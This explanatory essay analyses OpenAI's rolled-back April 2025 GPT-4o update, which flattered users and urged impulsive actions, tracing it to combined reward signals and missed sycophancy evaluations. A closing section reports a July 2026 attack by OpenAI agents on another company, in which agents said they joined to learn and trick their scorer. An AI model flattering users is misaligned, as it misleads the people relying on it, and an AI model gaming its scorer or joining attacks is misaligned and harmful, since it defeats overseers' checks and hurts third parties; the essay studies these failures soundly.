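On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using every week. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

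In its short first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed the behavior to too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Willison (2025), who blogs about software, called this account "relatively thin" but welcomed the much fuller one that followed on May 2.

That second account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that the company's reinforcement learning combines many reward signals, such as whether answers are correct, helpful and safe. The update added a signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also aimed to make better use of users' feedback, the model's memory of earlier conversations and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been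 limiting sycophancy. It adds that users' ratings can favor agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift.

Several changes can each look harmless and still do damage together. Suppose the combined reward for an honest correction is normally 0.20 higher than for flattery, and that each of three changes reduces this lead by 0.08. With any one of them, honesty still leads by 0.12. With all three, flattery leads by 0.04, and reinforcement learning amplifies such differences, as Shapira and colleagues showed. (OpenAI has not published its actual weights, so these numbers only illustrate the idea.)

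OpenAI's tests missed the problem. Its standard evaluations looked good, but none of those it used to approve a release measured sycophancy, even though its Model Spec explicitly discourages it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style. The company also gave the model to a small number of users and compared their reactions with reactions to the old version. These users seemed to like it, and OpenAI decided to release it despite the testers' doubts.

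The trial with users was a weak check on this problem. It measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which of two answers people preferred, and how much they used the model. A model that has learned to please users will do well on all of these. The expert testers at least judged the model by something other than users' approval.

OpenAI said afterwards that it would add tests for sycophancy and could block a release because of a model's behavior, even when users' ratings looked good. Its first account had promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, which is less reassuring. Long-term satisfaction may be a better measure than a quick thumbs-up, since some people eventually regret following bad advice, but people who never discover that the advice was bad may stay satisfied.

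The episode is good evidence that a chatbot can become more sycophantic in ordinary commercial training, without a researcher trying to make it so. It is weaker evidence that the thumbs ratings were the cause. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and it also trains its models on demonstrations before reinforcement learning. Several things had changed at once, and restoring the old version reversed them all, so the reversal couldn't show which change was responsible. To isolate the effect of the ratings, OpenAI would have had to train two versions that differed only in that signal and compare how often each agreed with false statements. Neither account reports such a comparison or says how often any version flattered people. OpenAI's explanation is more plausible because training on approval had a similar effect in Williams and colleagues' simulations.

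### The July 2026 incident

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) describes an attack by OpenAI's agents on another company in July 2026. METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that study risks from AI, investigated the attack and found that the agents' most common stated reason for joining was to learn how their work was scored so that they could trick the scorer. The investigators did not establish what in the agents' training had caused this. Their agreement with OpenAI covered only the agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration.

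Reinforcement learning could explain the agents' interest in the scorer, since rewards from automatic checks encourage a model to find out how the checks work. Demonstrations could also explain it, since Azarbal and colleagues' model learned its focus on tests from them. The agents' stated reasons aren't enough to tell whether the interest came from rewards, demonstrations or both.
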